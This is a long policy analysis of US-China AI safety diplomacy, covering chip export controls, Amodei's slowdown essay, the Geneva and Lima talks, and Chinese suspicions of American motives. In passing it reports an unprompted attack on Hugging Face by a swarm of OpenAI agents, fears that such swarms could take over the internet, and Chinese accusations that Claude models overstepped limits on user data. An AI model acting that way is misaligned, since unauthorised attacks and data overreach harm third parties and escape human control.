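The suspicion that Beijing claims to be behind in order to win easier terms has two precedents, its entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration, which went rather differently.

China bargained as a poorer country before it joined the WTO in December 2001, with some success. The organisation's farm rules exempted trade-distorting support for a crop from members' limits if it was worth no more than 5% of the crop's value, or 10% for developing members. China settled on 8.5%. It then cut its average tariff from about 15% to just under 10%, broadly as it had promised. But Beijing went on subsidising and steering its industries in ways that WTO rules restrained only weakly. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative's office told Congress that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry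 on terms that proved ineffective. An AI negotiator could fairly conclude that vague rules achieve little. The case is weaker evidence that Beijing ignores what it signs, because much of what Americans resent fell outside the clear commitments.

In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The terms were identical, but they arguably constrained China more, since Washington maintained that it did not steal secrets for American firms.

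The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful break-ins by the China-based groups it followed had dropped sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and some of the hackers may have become more careful. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, accused China of violating the agreement but acknowledged that the number of attacks had dropped since 2015.

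The cyber case supports McGuire's remedy more than his pessimism. Beijing made its promise after the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions, so pressure and negotiation went together. Chinese hacking stayed lower for some time, although neither side trusted the other and no inspectors checked. That result is better than "unlikely to abide" suggests, but a government would want more if the next violation might involve a dangerous AI model.

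### Analysts who think Chinese concern has grown

Despite his complaints about Geneva, Center thinks more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders talk about safety a little more openly. Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's work on Chinese AI, goes further in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He argues that the recognition of extreme risks is "no longer one-sided", and points to the Shanghai AI Lab's own tests for such risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Chinese researchers published roughly 60% more papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

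Singer still wants Washington to reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, but he offers little argument for this. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give a fuller reason in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution. They want experts from both governments to exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks, with each side adopting measures for its own reasons and not in return for concessions. They read the 2024 nuclear statement this way because neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. They also warn Washington not to use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for instance by pressing China to give up open-weight models.

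Such an arrangement would also offer Beijing no reward that could make its motives harder to judge, and it requires little trust. Brookings has run an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University for years, and its *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

The Brookings authors are closer to McGuire than their tone suggests. Like him, they want export controls kept off the agenda of the safety talks. But he wants the talks to lead eventually to limits on AI development, and they think that even discussing red lines should wait until the United States and China have rebuilt some trust.

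Mallaby is the exception. He supported the chip controls in 2023 but told The Wire China in 2026 that loosening them would be "a trade worth considering" if it secured a safety agreement with China. Friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect little interest in AI safety in China, but during an eight-day visit he had about thirty conversations on AI, and people raised safety without prompting. The head of one Chinese company told him he did not know how much longer the company could keep its models open-weight.

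Mallaby's sample was not neutral, because his Chinese publisher had arranged for him to meet readers of his book on AI, and he did not claim to have the last word. The book's translator warned him that there was "an elite conversation" about safety but little willingness in the Communist Party to do anything except accelerate. The visit is enough to refute the claim that nobody in China cares about AI safety, but it is a much poorer guide to what the government would give up.

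### If Beijing wanted chips

If Beijing would cooperate on safety only in return for relief from chip controls, it should have offered little cooperation without that relief. The Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls created something close to a test of this on 15 November, when it issued its rule on remote access to advanced American chips (BIS 2026). The Treasury, whose secretary was then preparing the safety dialogue, helped write the rule. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen four days later.

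| Date | What Beijing accepted | American chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over any use of nuclear weapons | Biden's controls in force |
| May 2026 | A new official dialogue on AI | Limited sales of the H200 chip approved since January, more advanced chips still barred |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | H200 still the most advanced chip on licence |
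| November 2026 | More cooperation on AI, and by Bessent's account a human role in military decisions | New rule against remote access, four days old |

The last row is evidence against a strict version of the suspicion. Beijing broke off climate talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan. This time China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new curbs, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks still promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The events of November also tested McGuire's remedy on a small scale, and the dialogue continued.

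But Beijing could have behaved in the same way while still hoping for chips. The H200 licences meant it was not negotiating under a complete ban, even if Chinese firms bought few of the chips. It may also have expected to do better later, since Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favours selling chips to China, though Bessent is more hawkish. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that China should now negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the two leaders met again in December. Nothing in the middle column required much of Beijing either. A government interested only in chips could agree to a hotline, a meeting and a statement of principle to keep the president well disposed.

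Mark MacCarthy, one of the two Brookings authors, rejects the premise that Beijing wants American chips at all. He wrote *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) the day after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. (China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation a smear.) MacCarthy argues that Beijing sees dependence on American chips as a weakness Washington could exploit at any time, and would accept slower Chinese chips for a while to escape it. The poor sales of the H200 fit his account, but the Commerce Ministry's anger at the new rule fits it less well. Beijing may want to avoid depending on American chips but still want its companies to have access to them until Chinese ones are good enough.

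### If Beijing wanted time

A country that is behind and wants time to catch up should welcome a proposal that the leader slow down. But when Amodei made one in September, Beijing rejected it, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. At the Geneva talks, a government trying to delay the leader would also have had good reason to exaggerate the danger of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegates dismissed American fears as academic.

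Amodei's proposal was a poor test because he joined it to tighter chip controls. Beijing could have liked the slowdown but rejected the essay over the controls. Amodei also wanted global cooperation on pacing. A slowdown that bound both countries might keep China in second place, while one that bound only American companies would let it catch up. A strategic Beijing would therefore oppose the first and welcome the second without saying so. Similarly, Center thinks Beijing may see American doubts about AI as a "window" in which to let the United States struggle with the problem while Chinese companies sell their models around the world. Beijing could use that window even while denouncing Amodei, since criticism in China Daily would not determine whether American laboratories slowed down.

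Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, offers an explanation that does not depend on either motive. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. That would explain the reaction to Amodei, but a government that was merely offended would have reacted the same way. A better test would be an American offer to slow down that left the chip controls unchanged and applied the same checks to both countries. Washington never made such an offer, and Trump had played down even Amodei's version.

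### What would count against the suspicion

Beijing could do little to prove McGuire wrong about its motives. If it refuses limits on its AI, he can say that it is protecting its chance to catch up. If it accepts them, he expects it to cheat and thinks nobody could check whether it did. If it accepts them after Washington has tightened the controls, he can attribute its agreement to that pressure.

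McGuire thinks China "extremely unlikely" to agree to measures that would meaningfully restrict its ability to close the gap. That prediction would fail if Beijing let foreign inspectors monitor its largest training runs while it was only months behind and the controls were in place. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best open-weight models, at an obvious cost to them, that would be weaker evidence against him, because Beijing might do so to protect its own networks. McGuire also predicts that pressure will make Beijing more willing to bargain. If Beijing suspends the new dialogue over the November rule or the next one, as it suspended the climate talks, that will count against his remedy, though he could reply that Washington had not yet pressed hard enough.

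McGuire told Mallaby that Washington should keep as large a lead over China as possible and slow China down wherever it can do so without hurting itself, so even strong evidence of Chinese concern about AI might not change his support for the controls. Mallaby thinks the controls have given the United States a lead of about six months, and he would consider giving that up for a joint rule against releasing the most dangerous models as open weights. His proposal does not depend on Chinese sincerity either. He points out that Washington struck nuclear deals with the Soviet Union in the same years that Nikita Khrushchev was stationing missiles in Cuba, because both sides had an interest in them. McGuire thinks the lead could reach two years, and he doubts that China would keep the rule.

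## What Chinese officials and analysts suspect, and on what grounds

McGuire wants Washington to discuss AI safety with Beijing while cutting China off from American chips. Many Chinese analysts think Washington already does both, and they doubt that a government worried about a shared danger would do so. A participant in Track II dialogues, unofficial meetings of experts from the two countries, set out their reasoning in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written days before the Beijing summit of May 2026.

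### The case at its strongest

Some Chinese experts ask why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety when the United States still has no general federal law on AI. American companies build the most capable AI models, so a government that feared those models would presumably start by regulating the companies. China, by contrast, makes developers register their models and follow content rules, which several agencies enforce. As these experts see it, Washington lets its own companies race ahead, restricts the country that is behind, and then asks that country to accept safety limits as well.

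Some Chinese observers see this as an old American habit. They say Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain its rivals when its lead in a technology is small, and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. By the spring of 2026 the American lead in AI looked small. The US government's testing centre reportedly put DeepSeek's V4, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American models.

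Checking a promise about AI may mean examining a company's training data, code and model weights, and some Chinese experts fear that foreign inspectors would use this access to collect intelligence. Inspectors who could only question a model from outside would learn much less about whether its developer had kept the promise. Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American commitment would outlast the president who made it. Congress or a later administration might drop the agreement and then accuse China of breaking its terms.

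A Chinese analyst could think the Americans are sincere, believe every warning about runaway AI, and still refuse an arrangement in which China accepts inspection now, stays short of chips, and relies on American promises that may last only four years.

American participants in the Track II meetings reply that California has a law on frontier AI and that federal agencies already have some power over AI companies. They add that an AI disaster starting in the United States would soon reach China. The Geopolitechs writer also suggests two reasons why Washington, if worried about AI, would need Beijing's help. If Washington kept dangerous models from terrorists and Beijing did not, the terrorists could get equivalent models from China. And if American companies had to wait for safety reviews, Chinese companies would catch up unless they had to wait too. An official could easily be moved by both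 the danger and the wish to protect the American lead.

The claim about an American habit fits 2026 better than the years before. Biden's officials arranged the 2023 and 2024 talks when they generally thought American companies were well ahead. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that seemed to close much of the gap. If the claim were right, Washington should then have sought guardrails, but Trump's new administration showed little interest in restarting the dialogue. It changed its mind after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in several countries. China was also catching up at the time, so either cause could explain the change.

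### Ministries, newspapers and scholars

Chinese criticism of American safety talk comes from several kinds of speaker, and they deserve different weight. Official statements are the best guide to what Beijing may do but weak evidence of what its officials privately believe. The Commerce Ministry matters most because it administers China's own export controls, including those on the rare earths that American manufacturers need. In September 2026 it described "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan presents that as a reply to Amodei's essay, which would mean the ministry was treating one executive's opinions as American policy. A report from the American public radio station WYSO says the ministry was answering the FBI's advisory on distillation, which would make the statement a criticism of the American government.

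Statements in state media don't commit the government to anything, though some outlets reflect its policy more closely than others. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, often signals official thinking, so foreign governments read it closely.

Scholars give the fullest reasons, but they aren't entirely independent. Many work in state institutions or advise the government, and state newspapers choose whom to quote. The six Chinese experts Global Times quoted in two articles that September all criticized the American proposals. The unnamed analysts in Geopolitechs were probably freer to speak, though readers can't tell how many there were or how typical they are.

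### Beijing's conditions for talks

On 30 August, less than four weeks before Xi was due in Washington, Yuyuan Tantian published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian demanded that Washington prove American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. It also said the participants must decide together where real security threats end and ordinary technological competition begins.

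The post accused Anthropic's Claude models of covert monitoring and of overstepping limits on user data. More broadly, it accused Washington of failing to police its own companies while trying to turn the boundaries those companies had set into global rules.

The demand for equal rules is reasonable and would be a fair test of American sincerity. But the two governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel in late September, even though Congress had passed no such rules. Beijing may never have meant the condition to be binding, or it may not have counted those arrangements as substantive. Either way, the post is better evidence of Beijing's resentments than of its actual requirements.

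Chinese officials also complained about Mythos. People familiar with their views told Bloomberg that the officials feared someone could use the model against China, and asked why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Anthropic had limited the model to a small group of partners and vetted security researchers because most of the software flaws it had found were still open to attack. That excluded nearly everyone in the United States too, so the restriction alone is poor evidence of hostility to China. But a Chinese power company may run the same software as an American one, and it could not use Mythos to find the flaws before an attacker did. If Anthropic or Washington told China about the flaws that affected Chinese systems, that would be stronger evidence of concern for safety than the restriction is of a lack of concern.

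### The September essay and the replies

Two weeks after the Yuyuan Tantian post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models, and thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

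His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

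Amodei also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and remote access, and prevent unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries. He wanted it to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Amodei needed the lead because he thought it determined how far American companies could slow down. If Chinese companies are seven months behind and keep up their present pace, American companies could delay their work by a total of seven months before the Chinese caught up. If chip controls stretched the lead to eighteen months, the Americans would have eighteen months for safety work. Amodei therefore saw the controls as part of the safety plan. From Beijing, the same plan looks like a way to hold Chinese companies back so that American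 companies can be careful.

Amodei's plan would also bring China in last. The democracies could settle their standards before asking Beijing to cooperate, and Beijing would get no relief from the chip controls in return. The China Daily editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told Global Times that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

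These are good points about the plan. Beijing was also harsher about Amodei than about his warning. On the day the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework which warned, as Amodei had, that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement. The critics paid little attention to the outside evaluators, who could have partly met Yuyuan Tantian's demand for independent checks.

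Global Times went further on 16 September, shortly after Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that the United States could not halt AI development without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who saw the same wish to contain China in Johnson's position and in Amodei's. If Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse are both pursuing containment, no American position on the question can count as evidence against this suspicion, a weakness it shares with McGuire's suspicion of China.

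One of those experts, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, did make a testable prediction. He said no American company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. By the end of November, both Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, were saying that their companies had slowed some of their development, and Altman said this had hurt OpenAI competitively. If their accounts are accurate, Ma was at least partly wrong.

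### Hong Kong

Amodei and Altman both published essays on 30 November. Within days, senior Chinese scientists rejected the call to slow down at a forum in Hong Kong held by universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. The South China Morning Post reported their remarks, followed by the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace.

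Neither man denied the danger. Gao favoured restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is similar to one of Amodei's November proposals, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory reporting of accidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

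The scientists could reject a slowdown for reasons unrelated to containment, since few researchers in a country that is catching up want to stop. But their position is more useful than Global Times's, because it separates who proposed a measure from whether it is sensible. Gong suggested that the two governments start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

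### Restrictions, with dates

Chinese complaints about denial have a solid basis. Since 2022 both the American government and American companies have restricted China's access to AI.

| Date | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce Department restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Limit Chinese military modernisation, weapons development and human-rights abuses |
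| October 2023 | It extends the controls to chips Nvidia had designed to fall just below the first limits | Close gaps in the 2022 rules |
| July 2024 | OpenAI starts blocking programmers' access from mainland China | Enforce its list of supported countries |
| December 2024 | Commerce Department restricts fast memory for AI chips and blacklists 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese | Slow China's production of its own AI chips |
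| January 2025 | It announces worldwide licensing of AI chips and the first controls on model weights | Prevent military use, weapons development, cyberattacks and mass surveillance |
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate | National security, according to Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Trump administration opens the way for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 | Support American jobs and revenue |
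| November 2026 | Commerce Department tightens Chinese companies' remote access to American chips in other countries | Stop them renting abroad what they cannot import |

Several of these measures came shortly before or after friendly meetings. The October 2023 rules appeared four weeks before Biden and Xi discussed AI dangers at Woodside, the December 2024 rules about two weeks after they met in Lima, and the November 2026 rule just before the Shenzhen summit. An official in Beijing could understandably see a pattern, but the timing is weak evidence of a plan because Washington changes its chip rules so often that some change will fall near almost any meeting.

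The controls do hold Chinese companies back. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Chinese executives named the controls and a shortage of computing power as main obstacles. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. One analyst suspected that the executives were exaggerating to persuade Beijing to let them buy H200 chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). But their pessimism is consistent with the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* that the United States has roughly sixteen times as much computing power for AI as China.

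The H200 licences fit the Chinese account less well, since a US government set on denying China technology would not have offered the chip. Chinese analysts can answer that selling China second-best chips keeps it dependent on them. David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, did want Nvidia to sell China everything but its latest generation.

American AI companies' bans on Chinese users are a weaker ground for complaint. China itself blocks ChatGPT, so the bans mainly affect Chinese businesses and programmers, many of whom get around them. Bloomberg notes that Anthropic's ban has not effectively stopped Chinese companies from using its products.

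### Did Washington need a pretext?

Washington did not need AI safety as a pretext for chip controls, because it justified them on other grounds. The Commerce Department cited military and human-rights concerns when it announced the first controls in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and more than a year before the first high-level talks on AI dangers. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan had openly said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

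Trump's second term offers better evidence that the United States had reasons other than safety for restricting chips. In January 2025 he made American "dominance" in AI official policy, and the following month Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The White House called its AI strategy "Winning the Race". In May 2025 the administration dropped the January rule on worldwide licensing, which had relied more than any other chip control on concerns about AI misuse, but it kept the main chip controls on China.

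The claim that safety is a pretext for the chip controls is mostly wrong, at least for the American government. It is harder to reject the weaker claim that people in the United States who worry about AI often want the tightest chip controls, while people who want to sell chips to China often dismiss the worry. According to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025), Anthropic asked the White House for stricter controls and for government tests of dangerous models in the same set of proposals. According to *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* (Woodhouse), Nvidia's Jensen Huang called talk of catastrophe fearmongering while lobbying to sell chips to China, and Sacks mocked AI "doomers" while supporting the sales.

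The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American chip controls in part to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the computing power it needs. As a result, Chinese officials hear many of their warnings about AI from people who also want to keep chips from China. An official could conclude in good faith that the warnings are a way to deny China chips, even if nobody designed them that way.

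Putting both requests in one essay makes this worse. If Amodei had asked only for an American slowdown, a cynic in Beijing would have struggled to explain it, because that would help China. But he also asked for a larger American lead, which gave the cynic an explanation. His essay may be sincere, but it was bound to be weak evidence of that to a reader who already doubted him.

### What the laboratories stand to gain

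The Chinese critics are right that Anthropic has a commercial interest. It charges for access to closed models, while Chinese companies give away weights that come close to the frontier and are much cheaper to run. Stricter rules on chips and distillation would handicap those competitors. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when Amodei wrote, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A slowdown that froze every company in its current place would benefit the leaders most.

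Some Americans share the suspicion. Industry supporters of open models have blamed Anthropic for pushing the Trump administration towards closed models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Amodei replied in July that Anthropic had never proposed banning open models, though he thought they might be riskier than closed ones. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War.

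But Amodei had openly defended chip controls twenty months before the essay. In January 2025, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called them "existentially important" without proposing any slowdown. His position put Anthropic at odds with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which later agreed to invest in Anthropic, and its ban on Chinese-controlled companies turned away paying customers. Trump's opposition also weakens China Daily's claim of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. He called the demand for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

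### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei's case for restricting chip sales to China depends on a claim that Beijing could never accept. In a letter published on 27 July, he argued that governments with enough American chips, including China's, could gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people with extreme severity. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes his worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons as secondary. Even if Chinese companies tested their models thoroughly, reported every accident and admitted inspectors, the danger that worried him most would remain, because it comes from the Chinese state having powerful AI at all. To Beijing, trying to keep powerful AI from the Chinese state is containment, whatever the reason. Amodei could answer that the threat is real even if China takes offence.

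The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as he says, which doesn't depend on whether he is sincere. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how long it would have to last, and how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination.

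Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it felt able to slow down, and none had a clear answer. She concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and that anxiety about China would persist whatever the benchmarks showed. If she is right, Chinese analysts have good reason to doubt that Washington will ever accept limits on itself.

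Amodei did not give a figure for a sufficient lead in his November essay either. He welcomed the incident channel and wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If an American government named a sufficient lead and stopped tightening the controls once it had that lead, Chinese analysts would have something to check.

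## What the record of talks shows

Both suspicions draw on meetings between officials of the two governments. McGuire's case against Beijing relies heavily on one day of talks in Geneva, while Chinese analysts complain that Washington asks for safety limits and gives nothing up. Readers can partly check these claims against whom each government sent, what it demanded and what terms it accepted, although most of the talks were private.

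### Who wanted to talk

Former American officials disagree about which government originally wanted the talks. McGuire writes that the Chinese government "has long sought such a dialogue", which he thinks it sees as a way to get American technology. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at Biden's National Security Council, gave almost the opposite account in a May 2026 podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He said that Biden's officials pushed hard to get AI safety onto the leaders' agenda and that Beijing at first gave them a "cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about chip controls. He thinks Beijing changed its mind when it saw that other countries expected the two powers to show leadership and that talking had little downside.

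McGuire and Gewirtz may be describing different periods. The Los Angeles Times reported that by the Woodside meeting of November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. But if Gewirtz is right about how the talks began, the American suspicion loses some support, because a government that hoped to use safety talks to get chips should have welcomed the invitation. He describes a government that agreed to talk because it had nothing to lose, which doesn't suggest that Beijing was worried about AI either.

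From January 2025 the United States was the reluctant side. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned eight months earlier that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether. If Beijing's reluctance in 2023 is evidence that it did not care about AI risk, then Washington's in 2025 is the same kind of evidence about Washington. In January 2026, three months before Mythos changed minds in Washington, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for official talks to resume, though he was not speaking for his government. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, interviewed alongside Gewirtz, thought the Americans were again the ones pushing the subject before the May summit, but he said he had no inside information.

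### Geneva, May 2024

Both governments went to Geneva planning to raise their own concerns, and neither expected an agreement. China's Foreign Ministry announced an agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). An American official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* described the meeting as an exchange of views on the technical risks of advanced systems and a chance to raise "respective areas of concern", which for the Americans included the Chinese military's interest in AI.

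About nine officials from each side met on 14 May, according to The Japan Times (2024). The American account below comes from the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese account comes from the Foreign Ministry's summary, which Geopolitechs translated and the Chinese government also published in English as CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

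| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the delegation | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Others present | White House, State and Commerce officials | Officials from the science, industry and planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office |
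| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Where rules should come from | A growing global consensus | A framework with the United Nations as the main channel |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |

The two accounts are similar in form, and each contains a complaint. The White House did not say what misuse it meant. Neither government mentioned loss of control, although the Americans who attended later described it as a main subject of the day's talks.

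Those later accounts are harsher. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese had dismissed American fears of runaway AI and quickly turned the discussion to export controls, and Center accused the Chinese of seeking geopolitical advantage. Singer, who did not claim to have been there, blames different expectations, saying that American technical experts met Chinese foreign-policy specialists who wanted the controls lifted.

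Nearly all the detailed accounts come from Americans, some given two years after the event. Officials who worked hard to arrange a meeting that achieved little have an obvious reason to blame the other delegation. The Foreign Ministry's summary confirms that the Chinese raised the controls. But nothing from the Chinese side confirms that they dismissed runaway AI, and according to the summary, both governments acknowledged that AI carries risks.

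The contrast between American experts and Chinese diplomats also needs some qualification. Chhabra and Center were national-security officials, and the American side included the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. China's delegation included the ministries that fund and regulate AI. The Americans may still be right about who did the talking, since a list of agencies doesn't show that. But the Commerce Department's presence gave the Chinese delegates some reason to bring up the controls.

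### Why Beijing might have sent diplomats

Beijing's choice of delegates has explanations other than a plan to trade safety cooperation for chips. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America, which manages relations with the United States, ran the talks. Its head would probably have raised the chip controls at a meeting with American officials on almost any technology, because diplomats are expected to press their government's main grievance.

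The Chinese government may also not have settled its position on these risks. In September 2025, sixteen months after Geneva, Sheehan asked people involved in Chinese AI policy about misuse and loss of control. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know their own view of it. Officials without a settled position would have had little to tell a foreign government about runaway AI. China also had fewer test results to discuss. Sheehan says that Chinese laboratories, busy complying with their government's rules, do far less voluntary testing for frontier risks than American ones. Beijing may also have kept engineers away for security reasons, since an expert who describes a country's safety tests reveals something about its models.

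These explanations would be easier to believe if later Chinese delegations included technical staff, as we would expect if the problem in 2024 was inexperience. So far it is not clear that they do. In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Cai Qi, one of the Party's most senior leaders, might lead the Chinese side of the new dialogue. They feared another mismatch, although a leader of his rank could at least have made decisions.

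The Geneva meeting supports the American suspicion less strongly than McGuire suggests. If the American accounts are accurate, it supports the charge that Beijing cared little about AI risk, at least in 2024. But it doesn't show Beijing using talk of AI risk to get chips, because the Chinese delegates openly asked for relief from the chip controls and apparently didn't profess concern about AI risk in return.

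### Lima, November 2024

Six months later, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves both countries free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, propose targets or advise the person who decides. The Los Angeles Times later described it more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on more detailed limits, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

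The two governments still took a year to agree on that sentence. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that they had no such agreement at Woodside. The United States had adopted the principle on its own in 2022, and Scharre (2024), a specialist in military AI at CNAS, called it "a low bar to clear" when the Geneva talks opened. A reporter told Sullivan that, a month or two before Lima, China had refused to sign a text from a summit in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan did not dispute this. When asked how Beijing's position had changed, he told the reporter to ask the Chinese (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

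If the reporter was right, China agreed with Biden to something close to what it had just refused in a larger group. Beijing may have had no objection to human control but disliked signing a document from a meeting hosted by an American ally. It may also have wanted a calm handover to Trump, since Xi said at his meeting with Biden that he was ready to work with the next administration. According to ThePrint, Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to stop resisting nuclear arms talks, so agreeing to a single sentence may have been an easy way to relieve that pressure.

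Neither side gave up anything that outsiders could see by making the statement. Sullivan said nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already intended to keep humans in charge. Under the separating condition, an act that requires almost no sacrifice from either a worried or an unworried government cannot show which kind of government it is. Sullivan claimed only that the statement was a start. He thought the danger lay in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything".

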